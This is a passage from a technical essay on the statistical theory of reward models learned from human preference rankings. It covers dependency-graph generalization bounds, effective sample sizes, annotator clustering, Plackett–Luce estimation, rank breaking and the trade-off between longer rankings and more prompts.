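A better test would have several annotators rank the same six responses and shuffle all the resulting pairs. The extra rankings should make overfitting worse if repetition causes it, since each response would contribute to more updates. If the cause is too few comparisons, they should reduce overfitting, because contradictory judgements would stop the reward gaps from growing without limit. OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second ranking would contradict the first on roughly a quarter of the pairs. A simpler check would keep three pairs per prompt with no response in common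 and shuffle those. Each response would then contribute to one update per pass, though each prompt would still contribute to three.

### Sorting comparisons into independent groups

A bound has to account for texts that comparisons share. The standard tool is a dependency graph, which has one vertex for each training example and an edge between any two examples that may be dependent. If no edge joins two sets of examples, the sets must be independent. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys the bounds that follow from such a graph.

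The method colours the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Examples of one colour are then independent, and the ordinary theory applies to each colour separately. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that suffices. The fractional chromatic number χ_f can be smaller, because it lets an example belong partly to several groups. Suppose five examples are arranged in a ring and each depends on its two neighbours. An ordinary colouring needs three colours. There are five pairs of non-neighbouring examples, and each example is in two of them. Giving each pair a weight of 1/2 covers every example exactly once, for a total weight of 5/2.

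Svante Janson used this idea in 2004 to extend Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent terms strays from its mean. For n terms, each within an interval of length M,

P(average exceeds its mean by t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/(χ_f M²)).

This is Hoeffding's inequality with n/χ_f in place of n, so n/χ_f acts as an effective sample size. Usunier and colleagues carried the argument over to learning in 2005. In Zhang and Amini's statement, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every function in the class, the generalization gap is at most

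2R* + M√(χ_f log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here R* is the fractional Rademacher complexity, a weighted sum of the complexities of the losses on the groups. For linear functions with scores between −B and B, the complexity of the scores themselves is at most B√(χ_f/n). The largest gap on the whole sample is at most the weighted sum of the largest gaps on the groups, so the standard proof applies within each group, where the examples are independent.

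Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, obtain a different kind of bound from the same groups. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution Q over functions, and it grows with the distance of Q from a distribution P that the developer fixed before seeing the data. Writing m for n/χ_f, their result is

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ))/m,

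where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and kl is the same divergence between two coins with the given error rates. This is the usual PAC-Bayes bound for m independent examples. Suppose that a reward model misorders 25% of its training pairs, that KL(Q‖P) is 300, and that δ = 0.05. With m = 30,000, the true error is at most 31.6%. With m = 450,000, the bound would be 26.6%.

### How many independent comparisons a ranking contains

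The effective sample size for ranked responses depends on what the bound is about. A developer may want to know how the reward model would do if people ranked the same responses to the same prompts again. In that case, the texts are fixed and only the rankings are random.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses the fact that, under the Plackett–Luce model, comparisons with no response in common are independent, even within one ranking. The model is equivalent to giving each response an alarm clock that rings after an independent, exponentially distributed time, with a rate equal to the response's weight, and ranking the responses in the order their clocks ring. The comparison of A with B therefore depends on different clocks from the comparison of C with D.

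The dependency graph therefore needs an edge only between pairs that share a response. For six responses, colouring this graph is equivalent to scheduling a round-robin tournament, with six teams playing fifteen matches in five rounds of three. No team plays twice in a round, so the pairs in each round are independent. At least five colours are needed because the five pairs that contain response A all depend on one another. Hence χ_f = 5, and the effective sample size is 450,000/5 = 90,000, or three comparisons per prompt. For a ranking of K responses, the effective number of comparisons per prompt is K/2, rounded down.

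A developer usually wants the reward model to work on new prompts, so the bound must treat the prompts as random too. An unusually hard or ambiguous prompt affects all fifteen of its pairs, so each pair needs an edge to the other fourteen, which requires fifteen colours. The effective sample size is then 450,000/15 = 30,000, the number of prompts, which agrees with the rank-by-rank argument in the previous section.

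For new prompts, the standard bound's error term of 0.08 therefore still applies. Counting every pair as independent gives 0.02, which is too small by the full factor of √15. For new rankings of the same texts, 90,000 comparisons reduce the error term to 0.05.

The guarantee of 30,000 covers the worst case, in which the prompt determines everything. For one fixed reward function, the variance of a pair's loss splits into a part V_b between prompts and a part V_w within them. If the responses to a prompt are independent samples and Plackett–Luce holds, the training loss on N rankings satisfies

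variance of the training loss ≤ (V_b + V_w/⌊K/2⌋)/N,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Longer rankings reduce only the part within prompts. If a fifth of the variance lies between prompts, six responses per prompt are worth at least 64,000 independent pairs from separate prompts, and no ranking length can raise the figure above 150,000. A uniform bound benefits less from this split. It would have to add one error term for 30,000 prompts to another for 90,000 comparisons, and the sum is no smaller than the error term for 30,000 lists unless something else shows that the average loss hardly varies between prompts.

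Counting each ranking as three comparisons can also be pessimistic. If an annotator orders six responses at random, the number of pairs that agree with the reward model's order has variance 7.08, by the standard formula for Kendall's rank correlation, compared with 3.75 for fifteen independent coin flips. The share of correctly ordered pairs is then as precise as it would be with 7.9 independent comparisons.

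All of these figures for fixed texts assume the Plackett–Luce model, and Wang and colleagues warn that the independence may be an artifact of that model. They use the independence to get many comparisons of A and B from one query, by including several copies of each in the list, but they think it improbable that one person would rank the copies independently. Suppose A has twice the weight of B, and an annotator ranks three copies of each. If each copy of A is paired with a copy of B, the model implies three independent comparisons, and the same response wins all three only a third of the time. A real annotator would recognize the copies and rank them together, so the same response would win all three every time.

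Comparisons with no response in common can also be dependent, though more weakly. If A is longer than B and C is longer than D, an annotator who likes long answers will tend to prefer both A and C. The two comparisons are therefore correlated when averaged over annotators, and a ranking of six responses may contain fewer than three independent comparisons even when the texts are fixed.

### Repeated prompts

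The prompts may also be dependent. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers, and one customer may send many variants of the same request. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and kept at most 200 from each user. They also put all of a user's prompts in the same training, validation or test set, which keeps that user's variants of a training prompt out of the test set. Under that limit, 30,000 prompts could still come from as few as 150 users.

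A few repeated prompts can greatly weaken a bound that relies on colouring. Suppose that 300 of the prompts appear twice among the 30,000 lists. Each repeated prompt puts one edge in the graph of lists, so the graph needs two colours, and the effective sample size drops to 15,000 although 98% of the lists have no repeat. Ralaivola and colleagues discuss the extreme case of a single edge, where the bound also halves the sample size, and suggest dropping one of the two examples. Dropping one list for each repeated prompt leaves 29,700 independent lists. The developer has to decide which lists to drop before computing the bound, or loosen the bound to account for having chosen among many subsets.

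Zhang and Amini describe an alternative that keeps all the data. If the dependency graph consists of separate trees, a version of McDiarmid's inequality adds a term for each tree and each edge instead of multiplying by the number of colours. In the example, this gives an effective sample size of about 29,100. But the resulting generalization bound requires a stable learning algorithm, meaning one whose losses change little when any single training example is removed. This condition is plausible for a linear reward model with a penalty on its weights, but much harder to establish for a large network.

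### Comparisons from a common pool

The idea behind the round-robin schedule goes back to work on U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. A U-statistic is the average of a function over all pairs, or all larger groups, in a sample. For n independent items z₁, …, z_n, each with its own label, let h(zᵢ, zⱼ) be the loss from comparing two of them. The terms in the average loss over all pairs are dependent because each item appears in n − 1 pairs.

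Hoeffding avoided this problem by writing the average over all pairs as an average of simpler averages, a technique now called decoupling. For example, four items form six pairs, and the items can be divided into two pairs with no shared member in three ways: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. The average over the six pairs equals the average of the averages for these three divisions. Each division contains two independent pairs, so ordinary inequalities apply. In general, a division of n items contains ⌊n/2⌋ independent pairs, and the average over all pairs is at least as reliable as the average over a single division.

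In 2008, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis built a theory of ranking on Hoeffding's method of dividing n items into ⌊n/2⌋ disjoint pairs and averaging over all such divisions. According to Ralaivola and colleagues, the three bounded the ranking error with Rademacher complexity and proved faster rates with a finer decomposition, also due to Hoeffding. Ralaivola's team recovers the effective sample size of ⌊n/2⌋ by treating the divisions as weighted colour groups. Their version also covers data in which only some pairs have labels, whereas the theory of U-statistics needs labels for every pair.

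Contrastive learning involves larger groups. Nong and Ledent (2025) consider a developer with a fixed pool of N labelled items who builds tuples by drawing the anchor and the positive from one class and the k negatives from the others. With ten classes of 100 items and k = 5, each class allows about 5 × 10¹⁶ tuples, but at most 50 of them can be chosen so that no two share an item. In general, the limit for a class with N_c items is the smaller of N_c/2 and (N − N_c)/k.

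They prove that if the developer minimizes the average loss over all possible tuples and the classes are of similar size, the excess risk is of order 1/√Ñ. Here Ñ is proportional to N divided by the number of classes when k is small, and to N/k when k is large. In practice a developer draws M tuples at random from the pool, which adds a term of order 1/√M. Once M is well above Ñ, drawing more tuples from the same pool brings almost no improvement.

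This first analysis requires an accurate estimate of the risk in every class, so the rarest class determines the result. If one class has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the number of items needed grows by a factor of 10,000, even if that class contributes little to the overall risk. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) lets the accuracy vary between classes and reduces the rate to √(max(k, R)/N) for R classes. This rate holds whatever the class probabilities, as long as no class holds more than half of the items and N is at least of order k².

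They also propose another estimate of the risk, which avoids the dependence on R by allowing negatives from the anchor's own class and then correcting for the resulting bias. If τ is the probability that at least one of the k negatives belongs to the anchor's class, the number of items needed is proportional to k/(1 − τ)². With 1,000 equally common classes and k = 5, τ is about 0.005, and the requirement falls from 1,000 to about 5, ignoring constants and logarithms. No bound of this type could do much better, since N items can be divided into only about N/k tuples that share no items.

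Ranked responses fit this setting poorly. Once every item in the pool has a class label, one can form new tuples without collecting more judgements. A ranking provides no class labels and does not compare responses to different prompts.

The fit is better when each response has its own label, as with the ratings of research ideas in *TIGER* or with mathematics answers that a program marks as right or wrong. A developer can then pair every right answer to a prompt with every wrong one. Zhang and Amini work out the dependency graph for this case and find an effective sample size equal to the smaller of the two groups. Two right answers and six wrong ones, for example, give twelve pairs but an effective sample size of two. This result applies within a prompt, and the number of prompts still limits generalization to new prompts, as it does for rankings.

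Some developers might also use responses to other prompts as examples of bad answers. That would come closest to the theory, with 30,000 prompts as the pool. Each comparison would then involve two prompts. There are about 900 million ordered pairs of prompts, but a set of comparisons in which no two share a prompt can contain at most 15,000.

### Annotators as clusters

Lists with different prompts, which have so far counted as independent, can be dependent if the same person ranked them. If 40 annotators split the running example's lists equally, one person's unusual taste raises or lowers the reward model's loss on 750 lists at once.

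Let ρ be the correlation between the losses of a fixed reward function on two lists by the same annotator, and let m be the number of lists per annotator. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

variance of the average loss = (σ²/N) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of the loss on a single list. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With m = 750 and ρ = 0.05, it is 38.45, so the 30,000 lists are worth only about 780 independent ones.

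Collecting more lists from the same annotators barely increases the effective sample size. If each annotator ranks 1,500 lists instead of 750, it rises from 780 to 790, and it can never exceed 40/0.05 = 800. Spreading the original 30,000 lists over 80 annotators raises it to about 1,520. Unequal workloads reduce it. If five of the original 40 annotators rank half of the 30,000 lists, it falls to about 350.

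A developer can check the assumed correlation of 0.05. If the share of correctly ordered pairs has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from list to list, a correlation of 0.05 means that the average share varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 20 × √0.05, or about 4.5 points. These differences would be easy to measure with 750 lists per annotator. If the correlation were 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 3,500. InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 points less accurate on annotators outside the training data, so they had evidently learned something particular to the annotators in it, but the correlation can't be calculated from an average loss of accuracy.

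The design effect reduces the effective sample size to 780 only if the 40 annotators are a sample from a larger population whose preferences the developer wants to learn. If the same 40 people will provide every future ranking, their tastes are fixed and their lists are independent given those tastes, so the effective sample size is 30,000.

A dependency graph doesn't distinguish weak correlations from strong ones. It has an edge between any two lists ranked by the same annotator, whether ρ is 0.05 or 1, so it needs 750 colours and leaves an effective sample size of 40. The table compares the consequences for the linear reward model with scores between −1 and 1.

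| Units that count as independent | What the bound would cover | Effective sample size | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | nothing, since the assumption is false | 450,000 | 0.02 |
| Pairs with no common response | new rankings of the same texts, if Plackett–Luce holds | 90,000 | 0.05 |
| Lists | new prompts, same annotators | 30,000 | 0.08 |
| Lists, discounted for ρ = 0.05 | new prompts and new annotators (approximate) | 780 | 0.49 |
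| Annotators | new prompts and new annotators | 40 | 2.2 |

The value of 2.2 is vacuous, because no single loss can exceed 2.13. The value of 0.49 is not much better, since a model that scores all responses equally has a loss of only 0.69. It is also not a proven bound, because the design effect describes the variance for one reward function chosen in advance. Using it in a bound for a whole class assumes that the correlation is the same for every function that training could have produced. Some functions, such as one that rewards only length, could have a much higher correlation than the developer measured.

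### Comparisons that depend on earlier answers

Developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones. For example, InstructGPT's developers collected most of their rankings on responses from the supervised model, but some on responses from policies they had already trained against a reward model. In such a dataset, each ranked list may depend on all the earlier ones. A dependency graph would then connect every pair of lists, and the effective sample size would be one.

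Martingales can sometimes be used to handle dependent data without reducing the sample size. A martingale is a sequence of running totals whose next step has an expected value of zero, given the past. Suppose that the developer chooses each prompt and set of responses using only past data, and that the annotator's ranking then contains fresh randomness. For a fixed reward function, the loss on the new list minus its expected value given the past is such a step. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality shows that the average of these steps is as close to zero as it would be with independent data.

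The guarantee, however, bounds the average risk over the distributions the developer actually drew from, which change as collection proceeds, rather than the risk on one fixed distribution. It is also harder to extend to a whole class of functions, because the standard proof exchanges real examples with imaginary ones, and here exchanging one list would change which lists the developer collected afterwards. With finitely many candidate functions, one can apply the inequality to each, which adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of their number.

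Wang and colleagues design algorithms for data of this kind. The first keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the policy produces a new response, the algorithm collects a comparison with a fixed reference response only if the remaining functions differ on the reward difference between the two. The number of comparisons depends on the eluder dimension of the reward class, which is the length of the longest sequence of responses in which functions that closely match on all the earlier responses can still differ on the next one. For linear rewards, this is roughly the number of features. A second algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the best and acts on the most optimistic of them, which reduces the dependence on this dimension.

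Both guarantees become weak when responses differ greatly in quality. The number of comparisons required grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. If differences reach 2, this factor is about 90. If they reach 10, it is nearly 500 million, because a comparison that almost always goes one way gives very little information about the size of the difference. The first algorithm also repeats the same comparison many times and treats the answers as independent. One annotator would probably give the same answer each time, so the repeated questions would have to go to different people.

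The martingale argument for a fixed population also fails when annotators rank many lists. After 100 lists from an annotator who favours long answers, the expected loss on that person's next list differs from the population risk. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, explain the difficulty using a game in which a learner commits to a choice of functions before each example arrives. The generalization gap is at most the learner's regret plus a sum of random terms, both divided by n, and these terms may not form a martingale unless the data are independent.

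Earlier work by some of the same authors makes the argument valid for data that arrive in time order by letting the learner see each example only after a delay. This works if the data are mixing, meaning the dependence between two examples fades as the time between them grows. Abélès and colleagues extend the idea from time to distance in a graph, allowing strong dependence between nearby examples but only weak dependence between distant ones.

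Fading dependence is a reasonable model for some influences on annotators. OpenAI's team answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and a clarification posted there could affect everyone's next few rankings. If the influence lasted for exactly 20 lists, taking every 21st list would split the dataset into 21 groups and give an effective sample size of about 1,430. If it faded gradually, a mixing bound could do better than one that treats the dependence as all or nothing. But an annotator's preference for long answers may not fade, and when it doesn't, their first list is as informative about it as their most recent one, so the remedy is to hire more annotators.

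## How much a longer ranking teaches

The bounds so far give a developer little reason to collect long rankings, because they allow for the worst case, in which the prompt determines everything. If the Plackett–Luce model holds, the annotator's choices are random in a known way, and one can calculate how much a longer ranking reduces the error in the estimated reward.

### Two estimates from the same rankings

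Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a linear reward with d features to N rankings of K responses. The full likelihood maximizes the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole rankings. The all-pairs estimate minimizes the total Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The measure of error is again ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ, the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences over the compared pairs. If scores lie between −B and B and the compared pairs cover every direction of the features, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error is at most

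C K⁴ e^(8B) (d + log(1/δ))/N for the full likelihood, and

C (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B))² (d + log(1/δ))/N for all pairs,

where C is an unspecified constant.

With B = 1 and K = 4, the factor in front of the full-likelihood bound, K⁴e^(8B), is about 763,000, while the factor for pairs is about 91. If C were the same in both bounds, the full likelihood would need about 8,400 times as many rankings for the same guarantee. With B = 5 and K = 6, the factors are about 3 × 10²⁰ and 485 million, so neither bound is useful.

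The comparison is misleading, though, because the bound for the full likelihood is loose. When K = 2, the two estimates are identical, but the factors in their bounds are 47,700 and 91 with B = 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute the K⁴ to their analysis. They didn't try to improve it because they assume that K is small, citing advice that people should compare no more than seven options at a time.

The proofs for the all-pairs loss and the full likelihood both divide the noise in the gradient of the training loss, taken at the true parameters, by the curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given amount of noise can move its minimum. In both proofs, the bound on the squared noise grows as K⁴. The all-pairs loss sums K(K−1)/2 terms that each contribute curvature, so its squared curvature also grows as K⁴ and the two factors cancel. For the full likelihood, the proof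 uses a lower bound on the curvature that doesn't grow with K, so the K⁴ from the noise remains.

The noise bound is loose too. Each ranking contributes one random coefficient per pair, and the proof bounds the size of these coefficients by the sum of their absolute values, which is at most K. Their Euclidean norm is at most √K, and using it instead would reduce K⁴ to K³.

### What a ranking is worth in pairs

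Another theorem by Zhu and colleagues ranks the two estimates in the opposite order. As N grows with K fixed, both are approximately normal around the true parameters, and the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance. This follows from a classical result that no well-behaved estimate has a smaller large-sample variance than maximum likelihood. The all-pairs estimate maximizes a product of pair probabilities that isn't the true probability of the ranking, so it loses some of the information.

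Their variance formulas become simple when all the responses are equally good. Take one independent comparison as the unit of information, and let H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A ranking of K responses is then worth

2(K − H_K) comparisons with the full likelihood, and 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) with all pairs.

These figures include a factor of one half that appears in the proof but is missing from the theorem's formula for the full likelihood. The table also shows what remains if the developer keeps only ⌊K/2⌋ pairs with no response in common, which are independent under Plackett–Luce. The last column gives the large-sample error in predicted score differences for the 30,000 rankings of the running example and a reward with 1,000 features.

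| Estimate | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 9 | Error in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.365 |
| Disjoint pairs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.211 |
| All pairs | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 0.144 |
| Full likelihood | 3.8 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 0.137 |

A ranking of six responses is therefore worth about seven independent comparisons, a little under half of its fifteen pairs. The earlier figure of 7.9 was for a different quantity, the share of correctly ordered pairs. Ranking six responses instead of two cuts the error by more than half. The choice between the two estimates matters far less. The all-pairs estimate loses 6% of the information at K = 4, 9% at K = 6 and 12% at K = 9, and the loss never exceeds 25% when the responses are equally good.

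For comparison, if B = 1, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-sample theorems limit the error in the running example to 1.7 for all pairs and to 359 for the full likelihood. No true score difference can exceed 2 here, so the bound for all pairs is barely informative and the bound for the full likelihood is uninformative.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9. They drew the features and the true parameters from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and fitted both estimates to between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates converged. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9. This result points in the same direction as the table, although the responses were far from equally good (two scores typically differed by about 2.4). The simulation is also an easy case for large-sample theory, since it had up to 500 rankings for three parameters.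 A reward model with thousands of features has far fewer rankings per parameter.

### Why information grows with responses, not pairs

In the table, a ranking's value grows roughly in proportion to K, although the number of pairs grows as K². Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, show that this is a general limit. They consider a fixed pool of M items, such as films, where each item has its own unknown score between −b and b and no features link one item to another. Each of N people ranks K items from the pool. Once every item appears in many rankings, no estimate can guarantee a total squared error below about

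(M − 1)²/(2NK).

The proof uses the alarm-clock description of Plackett–Luce. Suppose an observer could see exactly when every clock rang. These times determine the rankings, so they contain at least as much information as the rankings. There are NK ringing times, and each gives a fixed amount of information about one score. The N rankings can't contain more information than these times do in total, however many pairs one extracts from them.

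Hajek and colleagues prove a sharper limit, (M − 1)²/(N(K − H_K)), for estimates that are correct on average. If an observer could see the ringing times, K would replace K − H_K. A single comparison therefore keeps a quarter of the information in the ringing times, since (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25. A ranking of six items keeps 59%, and a very long ranking keeps nearly all of it.

Their upper bounds nearly match the lower bound. If each person ranks a random selection of items, the total squared error is at most a constant times M² log M/(NK), where the constant depends on b. This holds for the full likelihood, for all pairs, and for disjoint pairs, so all three need about M log M item placements in total (NK), which is log M times the minimum.

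Their simulation kept the number of placements fixed while K changed. They generated between 16 and 128 complete rankings of 1,024 items and cut each one into separate rankings of K items, with K from 512 down to 2. The squared error was about 4 times as large with pairs as with complete rankings when all scores were equal, as the formula predicts, and about 6 times as large when scores ranged from −2 to 2. A complete ranking contains 1,023 times as many pairs as the 512 separate comparisons made from it, so someone counting pairs would have expected a far larger difference.

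The simulation also shows that the constants are pessimistic. Raising b from 0 to 2 multiplies Hajek and colleagues' error bound for pairs by more than 700, but they note that the simulated error was much less sensitive to b.

### Which comparisons connect

Learning the scores requires rankings that connect the items, as well as enough placements. Hajek and colleagues describe this with a comparison graph, in which an edge joins two items whenever someone ranked both. If the graph has two disconnected parts, adding 10 to every score in one part doesn't change the probability of any observed ranking, so the rankings can't be used to compare items across the parts.

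The spectral gap measures how well connected the graph is. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which has each item's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negative of each edge's weight elsewhere. The gap is zero for a disconnected graph and small when only a few rankings link two large groups of items. The upper bound on the error for all pairs is proportional to √(NK log M) divided by the gap. Random selection makes the gap about as large as possible, proportional to NK/M.

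For reward models, the graph is as disconnected as possible because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. The 180,000 responses in the running example therefore form 30,000 separate groups of six. If each response had its own freely fitted score, longer rankings would improve the estimates within each group but give no information about responses outside it.

Shared features connect rankings of responses to different prompts. If the reward gives weight to politeness, a ranking of cooking advice and a ranking of tax advice both help to estimate that weight. In the theorems of Zhu and colleagues, the matrix Σ replaces the Laplacian, and they point out that Σ becomes a Laplacian when every response has its own feature. If no compared pair differs in some direction, Σ has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction, just as a disconnected graph has a gap of zero. Longer rankings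 therefore help with other prompts only as far as those prompts share features that the rankings have already measured.

### Partial rankings and bias

Breaking a ranking into pairs can also introduce bias, which means that the estimate converges to the wrong scores however many rankings the developer collects. All the pairs from a complete ranking are safe. Under Plackett–Luce, each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the true reward still minimizes the population risk of the pairwise loss. The dependence between the pairs increases the variance of the estimate but doesn't move that minimum. (The argument fails if the model is false.)

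With partial rankings, however, splitting each answer into pairs can bias the estimated weights. Suppose responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, and the annotator names only the worst. Each answer yields two pairs, in which the worst response loses to each of the others. Under Plackett–Luce, A is the worst with probability 11/105, B with probability 30/105 and C with probability 64/105. The dataset compares A with B only when one of them is the worst, so A wins 30/41, or 73%, of those comparisons, although its true probability of beating B is 67%. As the amount of data grows, the estimated weights converge to 5.8, 2.1 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1.

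If the annotator instead names only the best response, the same procedure recovers the correct weights, because A is the best exactly twice as often as B. The two cases differ because the Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down, and the same ranking read from the bottom up doesn't follow the model. A developer who collects complete rankings but trains only on the best response against the worst has a similar problem. In this example, the estimated weights become 8, 2.4 and 1, which puts the responses in the right order but makes the differences between their scores too large.

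Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out exactly which choices of pairs avoid bias, and Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, turned their result into a method for partial rankings. To avoid bias, a developer who uses any comparison that a response wins must use its comparisons with every response ranked below it, and give them all the same weight. This requires knowing exactly which responses rank above it and which rank below.

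Suppose an annotator ranks a first, can't separate b, c and d, and ranks e fifth and f last. The positions of a and e are known, so the developer can use the five comparisons that a wins and the one that e wins. The ranking also implies six other comparisons, such as b over e, but using them would introduce bias for the same reason that naming only the worst response does.

Khetan and Oh assume that the form of the partial ranking is fixed in advance. For example, every annotator might leave the second to fourth places unordered. An annotator who declares a tie whenever two responses seem close violates this assumption, because the form of the ranking then depends on the responses' quality.

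In one simulation, each person ranked 128 of 1,024 items but revealed the items at only eight positions. The unbiased method's error was inversely proportional to the number of rankings. Weighting randomly chosen pairs equally gave a biased estimate, but with few rankings this estimate could be more accurate because its variance was lower.

For long lists, Khetan and Oh's method saves much computation. The exact probability of a partial ranking is a sum over all the complete rankings consistent with it, and their number can grow factorially. The list from a to f has only six, one for each order of b, c and d. Annotators rank short lists, so a developer can calculate the exact likelihood and use all the information.

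The method also improves on the usual treatment of complete rankings. Its best weights count each of a response's wins as one divided by the number of responses it beat. In a ranking of six, the top response's five wins count for 1/5 each, and the fifth response's single win counts in full. Calculated as in the table, this raises the value of ranking six equally good responses from 6.4 to 6.9 comparisons, close to the 7.1 of the full likelihood. In simulations where people ranked their favourite items in order, Khetan and Oh found no visible difference between the weighted pairs and the full likelihood, while equally weighted pairs did worse.

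### Choosing which responses to rank

A developer who collects rankings over time can choose responses that are likely to be informative. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study this case under Plackett–Luce with a linear reward. They point out that earlier guarantees, including those of Zhu and colleagues, don't improve as rankings get longer and sometimes get worse. In each of T rounds, their algorithm, M-AUPO, offers the set of responses with the highest average uncertainty. If every set has K responses, the regret of the resulting policy is at most of order

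d/√(KT),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of d/(K√T). The two differ by a factor of √K. Going from two responses to six divides the upper bound by 1.7 and the lower bound by 3. In terms of rounds needed for the same regret, longer rankings save a factor of 3 according to one and could save a factor of 9 according to the other.

The alarm-clock model suggests that the upper bound is the accurate one. A ranking of K responses contains no more information than K ringing times, and if the features have bounded length, each ringing time contributes a bounded amount. The total information after T rounds therefore grows at most in proportion to KT, however the responses are chosen. For an ordinary linear reward, the regret should then be at least of order d/√(KT).

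The bound also does not depend exponentially on the size of the true parameters. Lee and colleagues describe such dependence as a fundamental limitation of most earlier work. It appears in the theorems of Zhu and colleagues because the proof uses the smallest curvature that any permitted parameters could produce for any comparison. Their large-sample variances have no such factor because these variances depend on the curvature at the true parameters, averaged over the comparisons that annotators actually made. If most of those comparisons have a predictable outcome, though, this average is also small, and the estimate itself is poor, not just the bound on its error.

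### Other kinds of noise

The Plackett–Luce model corresponds to adding Gumbel noise to each response's score and ranking the responses by their totals. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, extend part of the theory to any noise whose density has a concave logarithm, which includes Gaussian noise. They ask how many times people must rank the same K items for an algorithm to order the items correctly, except for mistakes between items whose true scores differ by less than ε.

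About V/ε² complete rankings are enough, where V is an upper bound on the noise variance. This number grows only logarithmically with K, and a matching lower bound shows that the dependence on V and ε can't be improved. The algorithm breaks each ranking into pairs and counts how often each item beats each other item. It doesn't need to know the shape of the noise, because the item with the higher true score always wins more than half the time.

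This is consistent with the gains from longer rankings, because here each additional item adds another unknown score. Hajek and colleagues' result is similar. With M = K, their lower bound on the squared error per item is about 1/(2N) for any K. When a reward has a fixed number of parameters, longer rankings improve its estimate because the added responses give more information about the same parameters.

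Alovisetti and colleagues also calculate how many more answers are needed when people report only their favourite. The number rises by a factor of 1/P_min, where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. This factor is at least K. It is 7 for A, B and C, and it becomes very large if one item is much worse than the rest, because two items that almost never win can't be reliably ranked against each other. A developer who wants a reward model to distinguish bad responses from very bad ones should therefore ask for complete rankings.

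### More responses or more prompts

The earlier bounds on the loss don't improve as K grows, but the error in the estimated reward shrinks, partly because loss and reward error are different quantities. In large samples, maximizing the full likelihood gives an expected excess loss on a new ranking of about d/(2N) nats, whatever K is. Longer rankings make the parameter estimates more precise, but they also make the loss of a whole ranking more sensitive to errors in the parameters, and the two effects cancel. With 1,000 features and 30,000 rankings, the excess is 0.017 nats per ranking, or 0.003 per stage when K = 6. Tewari and Chaudhuri's guarantee was 0.08 per stage, but it holds for any number of features, even when the Plackett–Luce model is false.

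The other part of the explanation is that longer rankings give no information about topics missing from the sampled prompts. Suppose that prompts fall into 30,000 equally common topics, that responses differ only in length, and that people's taste for length is different in every topic. A linear reward with one feature per topic describes this exactly, and the Plackett–Luce model can be true. In a random sample of 30,000 prompts, about 37% of the topics never appear. For the topics that do appear, ranking six similar responses gives about seven times as much information as comparing two. The theorems of Zhu and colleagues remain correct, but they measure error on the compared pairs, so missing topics don't count towards it.

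With 3,000 topics instead of 30,000, fewer than one topic in 20,000 would be missing, and nearly all the benefit of longer rankings would carry over to new prompts. The worst-case bounds don't improve with K because they must hold in both cases.

If generating and reading responses accounts for most of the cost, a developer might compare ways to spend a fixed budget of 180,000 responses. Pairs would cover 90,000 prompts, provide 90,000 comparisons and, in the example with 30,000 topics, miss 5% of the topics. Rankings of six would cover 30,000 prompts, provide the equivalent of 213,000 comparisons and miss 37% of the topics. Rankings of nine would cover 20,000 prompts, provide the equivalent of 247,000 comparisons and miss 51%. Going from two responses to six more than doubles the information, but going from six to nine adds only 16% and covers a third fewer prompts.

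## Annotators who disagree or contradict themselves

The value calculated for a longer ranking in the previous section depends on the Plackett–Luce model, in which every annotator draws from the same choice probabilities. Real annotators can depart from this model in several ways.

One person may answer the same question differently on two days. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by treating each answer as random, so someone who chooses A over B with probability 0.7 will contradict an earlier answer 42% of the time. Two people may instead have firm and opposite preferences. Three groups with firm preferences can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A person who finds two responses equally good may also have to choose one because the form doesn't allow ties.

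The cycle needs three responses. The other three cases can look identical in a dataset of single, anonymous comparisons. The table shows what would happen in each case if A beat B exactly half the time.

| Reason for the even split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Answers of "no preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
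| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
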